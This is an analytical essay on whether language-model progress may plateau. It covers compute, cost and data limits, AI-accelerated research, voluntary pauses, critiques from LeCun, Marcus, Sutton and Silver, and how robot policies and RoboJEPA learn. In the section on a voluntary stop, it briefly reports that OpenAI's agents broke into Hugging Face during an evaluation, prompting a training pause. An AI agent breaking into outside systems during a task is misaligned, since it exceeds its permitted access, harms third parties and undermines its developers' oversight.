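Local opposition could matter as much as engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local pushback. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. A company can move a project to another county or country, but moving delays the project, and delays strongly affect when power becomes scarce.

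### Money and the AI100 panel's warning

A five-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion on the same forum estimates, with $140 billion going to computing equipment and the rest to buildings, cooling and power supply. Ten times that would be around a fifteenth of annual US economic output. Even if each larger campus still produced better models, someone would have to pay for it. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but investors rather than customers finance most of the spending.

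Revenue also understates what customers would pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI by early 2026, mostly from tools that are free or nearly free. Companies could turn part of that value into revenue through higher prices or advertising, which would postpone the limit.

A company may stop increasing the size of its pretraining runs well before it runs out of money, because it can get more benefit from spending the money elsewhere. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that continuing the trend would have required 10^27 operations for GPT-5. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding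 than a smaller model from Anthropic.

In November 2026, a panel convened by Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) warned that scaling, which had driven the main advances of the past five years, was running short of new, high-quality data, and that computing power for the most advanced models cost too much. The 12 experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, also wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, they think future gains will come from better algorithms, from models that are smaller and from letting models reason for longer.

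The panel's claim is about the old recipe, not progress as a whole. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published the figures showing its pretraining loss falling faster than at any time since GPT-4. Those figures are consistent with the panel's claim, because a company can lower loss with better algorithms as well as with more data and chips. But they make it hard to conclude from a shortage of inputs that pretraining has already stopped improving.

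### What slower growth in computing power would do

An illustrative calculation shows how much a shortage of chips, power or money would matter. It uses the scaling law from the first section with an exponent of 0.05, and assumes that growth in computing power drops from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, about a quarter as fast in logarithmic terms. As before, gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply the growth in computing power.

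| Growth in computing power per year | Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Yearly fall in removable loss | Pace compared with the same case before the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | none | 7.7% | 100% |
| 1.5-fold | none | 2.0% | 25% |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 12.7% | 100% |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 7.2% | 56% |
| 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 4.0% | 30% |

The pace in the last column is a ratio of logarithms. For the fourth row, ln(4.5) divided by ln(15) is 0.56. The exponent α cancels out, so a different value would change how quickly loss falls but not the fraction of the pace that remains. The pace can also be roughly converted to ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective computing power grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At that rate, progress in the fourth row would slow from about 18 points a year to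 about 10, which is still enough to cover the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in a year.

The last row of the table matters because algorithms may not keep improving at the old rate when growth in computing power slows. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips, and some improvements help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues review, estimate that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

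Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. While A is smaller than T, a better algorithm raises ability in proportion. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't raise ability until the company increases its training compute. Real models probably lie between this formula and the simple multiplication in the table, so 56% is an optimistic figure for what would remain.

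### Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the progress since late 2024 may have come from a one-time increase in reinforcement learning as it caught up with pretraining in computing power. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power for pretraining and one for reinforcement learning. It can increase reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only roughly doubling its total computing power. After that, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total. xAI's Grok 4 may already have used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in 2025. If so, this source of extra growth should have been nearly exhausted by 2026.

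Reinforcement learning is also an inefficient way to learn. Pretraining corrects a network at every token, whereas a model that attempts a programming task may generate 10,000 tokens or more before it gets a single pass-or-fail result. That result carries at most one bit of information, and if the model succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, the average is about 0.08 bits.

This inefficiency means reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power, but it doesn't by itself make returns diminish faster. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much computing power as pretraining for the same gain, a graph of ability against the logarithm of computing power would shift to the right but keep its slope. The slope gets shallower only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on. That is plausible, because an attempt at a day-long task uses many more tokens than one at a ten-minute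 task and may still receive only one grade. Developers can reduce the problem by grading intermediate steps, at least where they know what a good intermediate step looks like.

Training a model is a one-off expense, but the company or its customer pays for longer reasoning every time the model answers. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* drew attention to an OpenAI chart with computing power on a logarithmic axis and performance on an ordinary one, which meant that each equal gain in performance multiplied the cost. A model that outperformed human experts but cost $1 billion for a day's worth of tasks would have little effect on the world.

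Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that recent progress on METR's tasks probably hasn't depended on ever higher running costs. A comment on it proposes comparing how quickly the cost of running the models doubles with how quickly their time horizons double. Progress would be unsustainable only if cost doubled faster than the horizon, since an engineer also charges more for six hours of work than for one. If both double every four months, AI stays equally cheap relative to people.

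OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra costs less fits this reply. Better base models also reduce the need for long reasoning, and pretraining improved again in 2026. At any given moment, longer reasoning brings diminishing returns, but developers have so far kept getting better results from the same amount of reasoning. If pretraining stalled too, they would have fewer ways to do this.

### AI that speeds up AI research

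AI's own contribution to research is the main factor working against a stop. In the illustrative calculation, algorithms that improved tenfold a year instead of threefold would fully offset the slowdown in computing power, since 1.5 × 10 equals 5 × 3. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. Economists ask the harder question of whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

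Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Working against this loop is the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (rise in research effort per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

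The first number is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast companies increase research effort. Both are estimated to have tripled each year, so it equals 1. The third is the 6.5 points mentioned above. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough figure for recent years. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain, and Cunningham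 and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the other numbers in the formula stay the same, his range implies that AI made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much one trusts engineers' reports about their own work. The programmers in METR's earlier experiment misjudged their speed, which is a reason to take Naam's lower range seriously.

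The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on whether they cover pretraining alone or every stage. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would already exceed it. But research effort may be growing faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Until companies publish better data, researchers cannot use the formula to tell whether the estimate exceeds the threshold.

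A strong feedback loop could still stall on the parts of research that AI doesn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI cuts what one of them needs to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was. Even if that process needed no computing power, the total would fall only to 50%. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress on one component looks explosive until the other accounts for most of the total. They also think AI may become much better at programming, mathematics and other checkable work without improving as quickly at the rest of what the economy needs. Language model progress could then speed up on some tasks and plateau on others.

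Time is another constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per cycle of the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. Training runs and chip deliveries take months, so that extreme is unlikely, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

Free Press Journal quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027". He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI could find many of them in quick succession, as OpenAI's models recently did with open mathematics problems. Mathematics may be a misleading guide, because testing a new training method requires expensive experiments and checking a proof does not.

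AI's help with AI research could delay a plateau even if it isn't enough to sustain progress by itself. In that case, progress would eventually slow if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing, but AI could still make up for part of the shortage for years.

### A stop by choice

Developers paused some of their training in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. That month, Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped further training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The published figures show no plateau from these pauses. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

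A lasting stop would require several companies to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that developers should "pace the frontier". According to The Vanguard USA, he called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Pachocki's November proposal would instead limit the level that models may reach until developers can monitor them better. A limit on the rate would make progress slower but steady, whereas a limit on the level would not affect progress until models reached it, and would then stop progress until monitoring improved enough.

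Pachocki's ceiling would depend partly on log-perplexity, and a limit on log-perplexity alone would not stop progress from post-training. But his ceiling does have an advantage over a limit on computing power, which would not prevent developers from using that power more efficiently. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such efficiency gains.

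Developers would find it hard to agree on a limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as observing that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Hindustan Times asks whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would accept a cap at all. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that in October Sam Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

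Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It is the closest thing to a shared framework, but it relies on the companies to regulate themselves and is not legally enforceable. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman wants to discuss perplexity limits under the accord.

The companies also have reasons to continue. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying in September that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defending against other AI, although Pachocki added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A developer that expects its rivals to keep training has a stronger reason to do the same, so even a company that favours a limit may refuse to observe it alone.

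It is unclear whether any such limit would apply to robots. Press accounts of Pachocki's proposal discuss language models but not robot models. A policy that outputs movements has no log-perplexity on code, and the loss of a world model trained on video is on a different scale, so a ceiling of 0.70, for example, would be meaningless for either. Computing power can be measured for both kinds of model, but a cap on it would restrict only the largest ones.

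Vision-language-action models are a harder case because each contains a vision-language model. If the limit covered that model's developer, the part that understands language and images would stop improving once it reached the limit, but engineers could keep collecting robot recordings and training on them. Google and Nvidia, which both signed the accord, also develop robot models. They could move chips and staff to robotics if the limit covered only language models, but not if it covered all large training runs.

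## The argument that learning from text has a ceiling

Several well-known AI researchers expect language models to reach a limit that more text, chips or money would not remove, because they think predicting text is the wrong way to learn about the world. If they are right, language models could level off while systems that learn in other ways keep improving. Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued this for years. He now runs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models, so he also has a commercial interest in the argument. Gary Marcus, Richard Sutton, David Silver and Fei-Fei Li also doubt that text is enough, but their reasons could be right even if LeCun's are wrong.

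### How much of the world is in text

One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data in a language model's training text with the amount a young child takes in through sight. In slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) puts a typical model's training text at 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the child's two million optic nerve fibres each carry about one byte per second, which gives a total of about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the model's text.

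The comparison counts bytes, which is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Two glances at the same room are almost identical, while people write down mostly what they think is worth recording. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of this data and still learn to talk and reason. Sensory data is plentiful, though. By LeCun's count, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, so a developer who could train models on video as efficiently as on text would not run short of data.

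Li, who founded World Labs, focuses on what text contains rather than how much of it there is. In an essay quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), she writes that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface or how objects respond to force. Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which depends on the mug's shape, the hand's motion and the contact between them. People rarely write down details such as how hard to squeeze a particular mug, though a textbook may explain friction.

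This is a good reason to expect that robots need more than text, but a weaker reason to expect language models to plateau. LeCun himself seems to accept that language models suit some kinds of data and not others. In October 2026, he said that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). In a July talk, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensor signals (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*). If the limit applies only to such signals, language models could keep improving at programming and mathematics for years while robotics advanced by other methods.

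### LeCun's error calculation

LeCun has also argued that language models must fail at long answers because of how they write. They are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and treat everything they have already written as given. Suppose each step carries a probability e of a mistake that ruins the answer for good. The probability that an answer of n steps is correct is then

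P = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It falls to 0.7% for 500 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Training can lower the error rate, but that only postpones the failure. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about every 700 at 0.1%. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that LeCun was still calling autoregressive language models "doomed" in September 2025.

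The algebra is correct. As Miranda points out, the dispute is over the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from them. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that every token carries the same risk of error. It cites a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. These include factual claims and logical connectives, while the rest are easy to predict from grammar and nearby words.

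Concentrating the risk in a few tokens does not by itself make long answers more reliable. If nine tokens in a hundred carry all the risk, an average error rate of 1% means each key token has about an 11% chance of being wrong, and the passage is correct 0.889^9, or 35%, of the time. Long answers become more reliable than LeCun's formula predicts only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but the 9% figure doesn't support this, because with a constant share, a text ten times as long would have ten times as many key tokens.

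Letting the model recover makes a much bigger difference. Miranda suggests treating it as switching between two states, on track and off track. Suppose it still goes wrong at 1% of steps, but has a 10% chance of recovering at each step once off track. In the long run it is on track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, of the time, whether the answer has 100 steps or 100,000. If the chance of recovering is only 1%, it is on track 50% of the time. Miranda proposes fitting this model and LeCun's formula to real success rates at different lengths, but reports no results.

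Current models do recover from their own errors, but not reliably. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably fix an error when someone attributes it to another source, but miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" removes 89.3% of this blind spot, so the models evidently had the ability to correct themselves and were not using it. Reinforcement learning encourages self-correction because an attempt that recovers from an error still earns the reward. Polished text, by comparison, contains few examples of writers noticing and fixing their mistakes.

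*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats early errors as the main structural weakness of these models, since a model cannot take back a token it has written. In *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) let a model return to recent tokens and replace them. But a model doesn't have to delete an error if it can correct it in later text, as a mathematician might correct a wrong line in a notebook by writing another below it.

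A model can also make several attempts at a problem and choose the most common answer. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from this method on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. The method works when the attempts make different mistakes, but it doesn't help when the model never learned a necessary fact.

Long tasks show roughly how far the formula is from practice. A model that writes 100,000 tokens during a programming job and succeeds half the time would need an unrecoverable error rate of about 0.0007% per token. Errors might be that rare, but more plausibly the model makes many more and repairs most of them. LeCun's remark about mathematics is also hard to reconcile with his calculation, because an uncorrected slip does the most damage in a long proof, and language models have been solving open problems.

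Refuting the calculation does not show that language models can plan. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argued that accumulating errors are only part of the worry about planning. LeCun's claim about sensory data does not depend on the calculation.

### Marcus on reliability

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are too unreliable to work alone and need symbolic parts, which are programs that follow explicit rules, such as calculators, databases and proof checkers. A network that has seen many multiplications may still get a new one wrong, whereas a calculator applies the same procedure every time. Researchers call the combination neurosymbolic AI.

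Unreliability matters most when nobody checks the work between tasks. If a job consists of 20 tasks that must all go right, a system that succeeds at 95% of tasks finishes the job 36% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% finishes it 82% of the time. This calculation applies LeCun's formula to whole tasks and has the same weakness, because it leaves out the possibility that a supervisor or a test catches a failed task so it can be redone.

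Marcus sees the code interpreters and verification tools in recent products as vindicating neurosymbolic AI. He expects these tools to help most in programming and mathematics, and suspects that current methods may not solve problems such as invented facts. His view fits the evidence that progress has sped up mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked. But his argument implies a ceiling for neural networks on their own, and developers now sell them combined with such tools.

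### Sutton and Silver on learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver argued in a 2025 essay that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and Silver led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at Google DeepMind. In their view, a system that learns from human data cannot go far beyond what people already know, and developers had nearly used up the best of that data in mathematics, coding and science. An agent should instead act and learn from the results over months or years. Its rewards should come from events in the environment, such as a change in a patient's heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of its answer. Their example of success is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

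Developers had begun to adopt part of this method before the essay appeared, as OpenAI did with o1. o1's large lead over GPT-4o is fair evidence for Sutton and Silver's method, but it was also an advance in language models. It depended on text prediction too, because a network that had never seen code would almost never write a working program by chance, and reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

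Developers have been slower to adopt the idea of an agent that keeps learning for as long as it is in use. Most train a model, release it and leave its parameters fixed until the next version. Experience is also much easier to gather in some fields than in others. A Go program can play millions of games because the rules are simple and exact, but a robot learning to fold shirts has to fold them one at a time or rely on an imperfect simulator.

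### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative to next-token prediction is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each video frame into an embedding, a long list of numbers that describes what the frame shows. A second network, the predictor, takes the embedding of the current frame and predicts the embedding of the next one. For a robot, the predictor also receives the action the robot is about to perform. Training adjusts the predictor to bring its prediction closer to the encoder's embedding of the actual next frame. If an embedding had only two numbers, and the predictor produced (0.2, 0.7) where the encoder produced (0.3, 0.5), the error would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

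A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network could try to predict every pixel, but it would use much of its capacity on details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA predicts embeddings, so it can ignore the leaves if its encoder omits them.

Letting an encoder leave out details has risks. An encoder and predictor that train together can reach zero error by giving every frame the same embedding, so designers have to prevent this collapse. The encoder might also drop a detail that matters, such as a crack in a cup. And a predictor that makes a single guess cannot express that the cup may fall either left or right, whereas a language model can easily assign a probability to each outcome.

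### RoboJEPA

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), published in October by Meta researchers and colleagues, is the largest test of the idea on robots so far. The team trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, using no text. They kept the encoder fixed, which rules out collapse.

To control a robot arm, the system starts from a photograph of the desired result. It generates 4,096 candidate sequences of five movements, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and compares it with the photograph's embedding. It keeps the 20 best, generates new candidates similar to them, and repeats the search. The arm then makes the first two movements, and the system plans again.

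RoboJEPA predicts several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in as inputs, so it is autoregressive like language models, and its errors also accumulate. Zholus and colleagues reduced the problem by training it on its own predictions as well as on real frames, which resembles what reinforcement learning does for language models.

Prediction error fell with computing power along the curve

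L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error floor and C is the computing power used for training, as in a language model's scaling law. The extra term γ ln C lets the exponent change as C grows. For simulated kitchens, the fitted values imply that ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the error above the floor at the smallest budgets and about 60% at the largest.

Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. It missed by 0.0006 on recordings from a real robot and by 0.0014 on the simulated kitchens, while an ordinary power law missed by 0.0020 and 0.0037. The curve's misses look small partly because most of the error is a floor that more training cannot remove. For the kitchens, the curve gives an error of about 0.183 at the largest budget, of which 0.171 is floor. The miss of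 0.0014 is less than 1% of the total but about a ninth of the 0.012 above the floor. The extrapolation was also short, from 2 billion parameters to 8 billion.

Lower prediction error generally made the robot more successful, but the gains were uneven. The table gives success rates on a real arm for some of the model sizes, with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, for reference.

| Model | Grasp an object | Lift and hold it | Pick and place |
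|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Grasping and lifting improved a great deal, but pick and place improved little. With about 30 trials per model, the differences between models on that task could be chance. π0.5 did much better at pick and place and much worse at the other tasks, perhaps because its robot training data rarely used words like "lift". It is only loosely comparable to the other models, since it received written instructions instead of a photograph and had extra training on data from this type of robot.

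In simulation, some abilities appeared only above a certain amount of training. For example, no model could push an object towards a target until training reached about 10^22 operations. Harder tasks required more than low error over a few steps. When the arm had to reach around an obstacle, models trained to predict two steps ahead from their own outputs did not improve consistently with size, and a 300-million-parameter model beat a 1-billion-parameter one. Training them to predict ten steps ahead fixed this.

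RoboJEPA shows that a method without text can improve predictably with scale, as language models have long done. It doesn't show that the method has a higher ceiling. The largest run used about 10^23 operations, around a thousandth of what a leading language model may use, and was already close to the best result its data allowed. Zholus and colleagues think further progress will probably require more varied robot recordings, not just larger models.

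### The shifting boundary of "language model"

The products that people call language models now take images, learn by reinforcement and run programs as well as predict text. Image input at least partly addresses the objections of Li and LeCun, reinforcement learning those of Sutton and Silver, and program execution those of Marcus. If developers later added a JEPA-style predictor, many people would probably still call the result a language model. Language models might then never plateau, but only because people kept applying the name to whatever was still improving.

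The critics can also change what they count as text prediction. They can credit any new success to methods borrowed from elsewhere and say that text prediction itself had stalled. The flat stretch in OpenAI's log-perplexity before 2026 would fit that claim.

Whether text prediction has a ceiling is a scientific question, separate from the partly commercial question of whether the companies that sell language models will stall. Those companies could pass a ceiling on text prediction by changing methods. The effect on a robot would depend on the method it uses, whatever its maker calls the product. A robot policy that starts from a vision-language model could suffer if text and image prediction stalled, while a RoboJEPA planner would be unaffected.

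### What each side would accept as proof

LeCun says we still lack robots that can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and cars that can drive themselves everywhere, though he says any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours. Building either would count against him only if its abilities came mostly from a language model. A fairer test would train two robot planners on the same recordings with the same computing power, one starting from a vision-language model and the other from video alone.

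Marcus would want to see time horizons at 95% or 99% success, and sensible discussion of a two-hour film that nobody has seen before. He also predicted in May 2026 that Claude Mythos would complete less than 20% of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work, and would bring no meaningful improvement in physical jobs. These tests measure a whole product, which may include symbolic tools. If a language model with a proof checker passed them, Marcus could still credit the proof checker, so researchers would have to run the tests with and without the symbolic tools.

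The strongest support for Sutton and Silver's argument would be an agent that, like AlphaZero, started without human text but overtook language models in a field less clearly defined than board games, such as designing experiments. A language model that started from text and went on to discover much that people did not know would count against their claim about human data, unless it had learned mostly from experience.

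Those who expect language models to keep improving should also say what evidence would count against their view. The clearest would be if log-perplexity stopped falling on many kinds of text while developers kept adding computing power and good data, and reinforcement learning also stopped improving the models' abilities. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but the company measured it on code, where LeCun already accepts that language models do well.

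## How robots learn and what they can do now

If language models plateau, robots can keep improving only if robotics can still advance in ways that don't depend on them. A robot maker that had run out of useful recordings of movement would stop making progress even if language models were improving quickly.

The leading robotics companies have largely stopped training a separate policy from scratch for each object-handling task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts with a large pretrained model. Some start with a model that generates video or one trained on huge numbers of simulated movements. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind build on vision-language models.

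### From camera image to joint movement

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a typical vision-language-action model. It receives an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist. The vision-language part cuts the pictures into patches, turns the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers, and relates them to one another, so that the word "cup" is linked to the patches that show the cup. A second network, the action expert, combines the result with the current positions of the arms and grippers, then generates the next 50 movements together as an "action chunk".

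The action expert produces the chunk by a method called flow matching. During training, a program mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε, and the network has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement:

mixed movement = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

direction to predict = a − ε

The number τ sets the mixture, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the recorded movement. Suppose the recorded movement is 4 cm forward, the noise is 1 cm backward and τ is 0.6. The network receives the mixed movement, 2 cm forward, along with the pictures and the instruction. It should output 5 cm, the difference between the recorded movement and the noise. When the robot is operating, there is no recorded movement, so the network starts from noise and repeatedly adds a fraction of the difference it predicts. The model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the robotics team of the electronics company Xiaomi, does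 this in five steps. With perfect predictions, each step in this example would add 1 cm, taking the movement from −1 cm through 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 4 cm.

Flow matching is more complicated than predicting the single best movement, but it works better when there are several good movements. If people in the recordings passed an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, their average path would run straight into it. Flow matching can produce a path on either side, depending on the noise it starts from.

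Xiaomi's model expresses each arm movement as a change in the gripper's position and angle. Conventional software works out which joint angles would produce that change, and motor controllers correct the joints, typically hundreds of times a second or more. The large network runs much less often. Lumo-1, a model that the robot maker Astribot describes in *Mind to Hand* (2025), takes in 30 frames a second and predicts up to 40 frames ahead, or 1.33 seconds. Planning movements in chunks gives a slow network time to compute the next ones, but if the cup slips just after the robot has planned a chunk, the robot may briefly carry on as if it were still holding it.

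### Where the steps fail

Cameras miss things that matter for handling objects. The gripper often hides the part of an object it is about to touch, and a picture doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing. Wu and colleagues tried to improve LingBot-VLA by training it to estimate depth. Its average success rate rose only from 16.2% to 16.9%, and it fell on two of the four robots.

Robots may need a sense of touch less than engineers assumed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of "Olympic" tasks for robots says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras, after learning from hundreds of demonstrations. However, Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success rate on these tasks at about 52%, so the result doesn't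 show that cameras are enough for reliable work.

The language part of a robot's model can get worse while the robot learns to move. After Astribot trained Lumo-1 on recordings from many robots, the model's score on a test of locating places in pictures fell from 69 to 64. It also became worse at following unfamiliar instructions, such as one to move "the animal that eats bamboo". A later stage of training, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before acting, reversed much of the decline. Xiaomi tries to prevent this kind of decline by mixing one part of ordinary vision-language data with nine parts of movement data.

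Errors in the action part build up much as they do in LeCun's argument about text. If a gripper arrives a centimetre too far to the left, the scene differs slightly from the training recordings, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Skilled demonstrators seldom make such mistakes, so they seldom show how to recover from them. When Astribot's engineers taught their robot to heat food in a microwave, they recorded extra corrections for the door and the knob, which required the most precision.

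Many policies also have little memory. Astribot asked its robot to put one toy octopus in a box. A version that predicted only the next subtask put one in and then went to pick up another, because the scene still looked like the start of the task. After the engineers also trained the robot to predict whether each subtask was complete, it stopped correctly.

### Where the training recordings come from

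In teleoperation, a person steers the robot, often with a virtual reality headset or a matching pair of arms, while a computer records the camera pictures and the commands. These recordings are exactly the data a policy needs, but each hour of recording requires a robot and a trained operator. Wu and colleagues used about 20,000 hours from nine kinds of two-armed robot.

Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings without robots by giving people handheld grippers with cameras attached. People used them in homes, shops, factories, offices and outdoors. There were too many recordings to describe by hand, so the team cut them into pieces of equal length and had a vision-language model describe what changed in each, which took about two weeks. But a person can move a handheld gripper in ways that a robot arm can't follow, so Xiaomi trained its model on about 10,000 more hours, including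 over 7,200 from its own robots, to connect the movements to real arms and to the instructions people normally give.

Ordinary video of people at work is cheaper still, but it doesn't record joint angles or forces. Engineers have to estimate how the hands moved and then convert five-fingered movements into movements a gripper can make. If either step contains an error, the robot learns the wrong movement.

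Simulation gives robots unlimited attempts and records each one perfectly, but the practice is useful only if the simulated physics is close enough to reality. Friction, soft materials and contact are hard to simulate accurately. LingBot-VLA succeeded in 89% of attempts on 50 tasks in tidy simulated scenes and in 17% of attempts on 100 real-world tasks. The tasks were different, so simulation doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap is a good reason not to treat simulated scores as forecasts of real performance.

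### Goldberg's data gap

In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train a leading language model. If the person read day and night, that would be about 880 million hours. Roboticists have nothing comparable, and Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are smaller by a factor of nearly 9,000.

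One objection is that hours, like the bytes in LeCun's comparison of text and sight, are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A robot also doesn't have to learn everything from movement. The vision-language model can already recognize a sink and has learned that dirty cups go there, so the recordings mainly have to teach it how to move them. Companies are also learning to collect data faster, as Xiaomi has with its handheld grippers.

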